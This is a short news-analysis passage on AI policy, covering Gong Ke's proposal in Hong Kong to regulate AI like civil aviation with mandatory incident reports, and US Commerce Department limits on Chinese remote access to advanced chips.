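Some influential Chinese experts want safety rules but not a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports, according to the Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* from DonanımHaber. Aviation is a promising model for commercial AI, but an airline cannot easily hide a crash, and civil aviation rules do not reveal what an air force is doing.

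Meanwhile, Washington has tightened the controls that need no Chinese consent. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those in data centers abroad that Chinese customers had been allowed to rent. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip it can buy under license, because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. If Chinese manufacturers catch up, American sales records will cover fewer of the chips that China's army could use.
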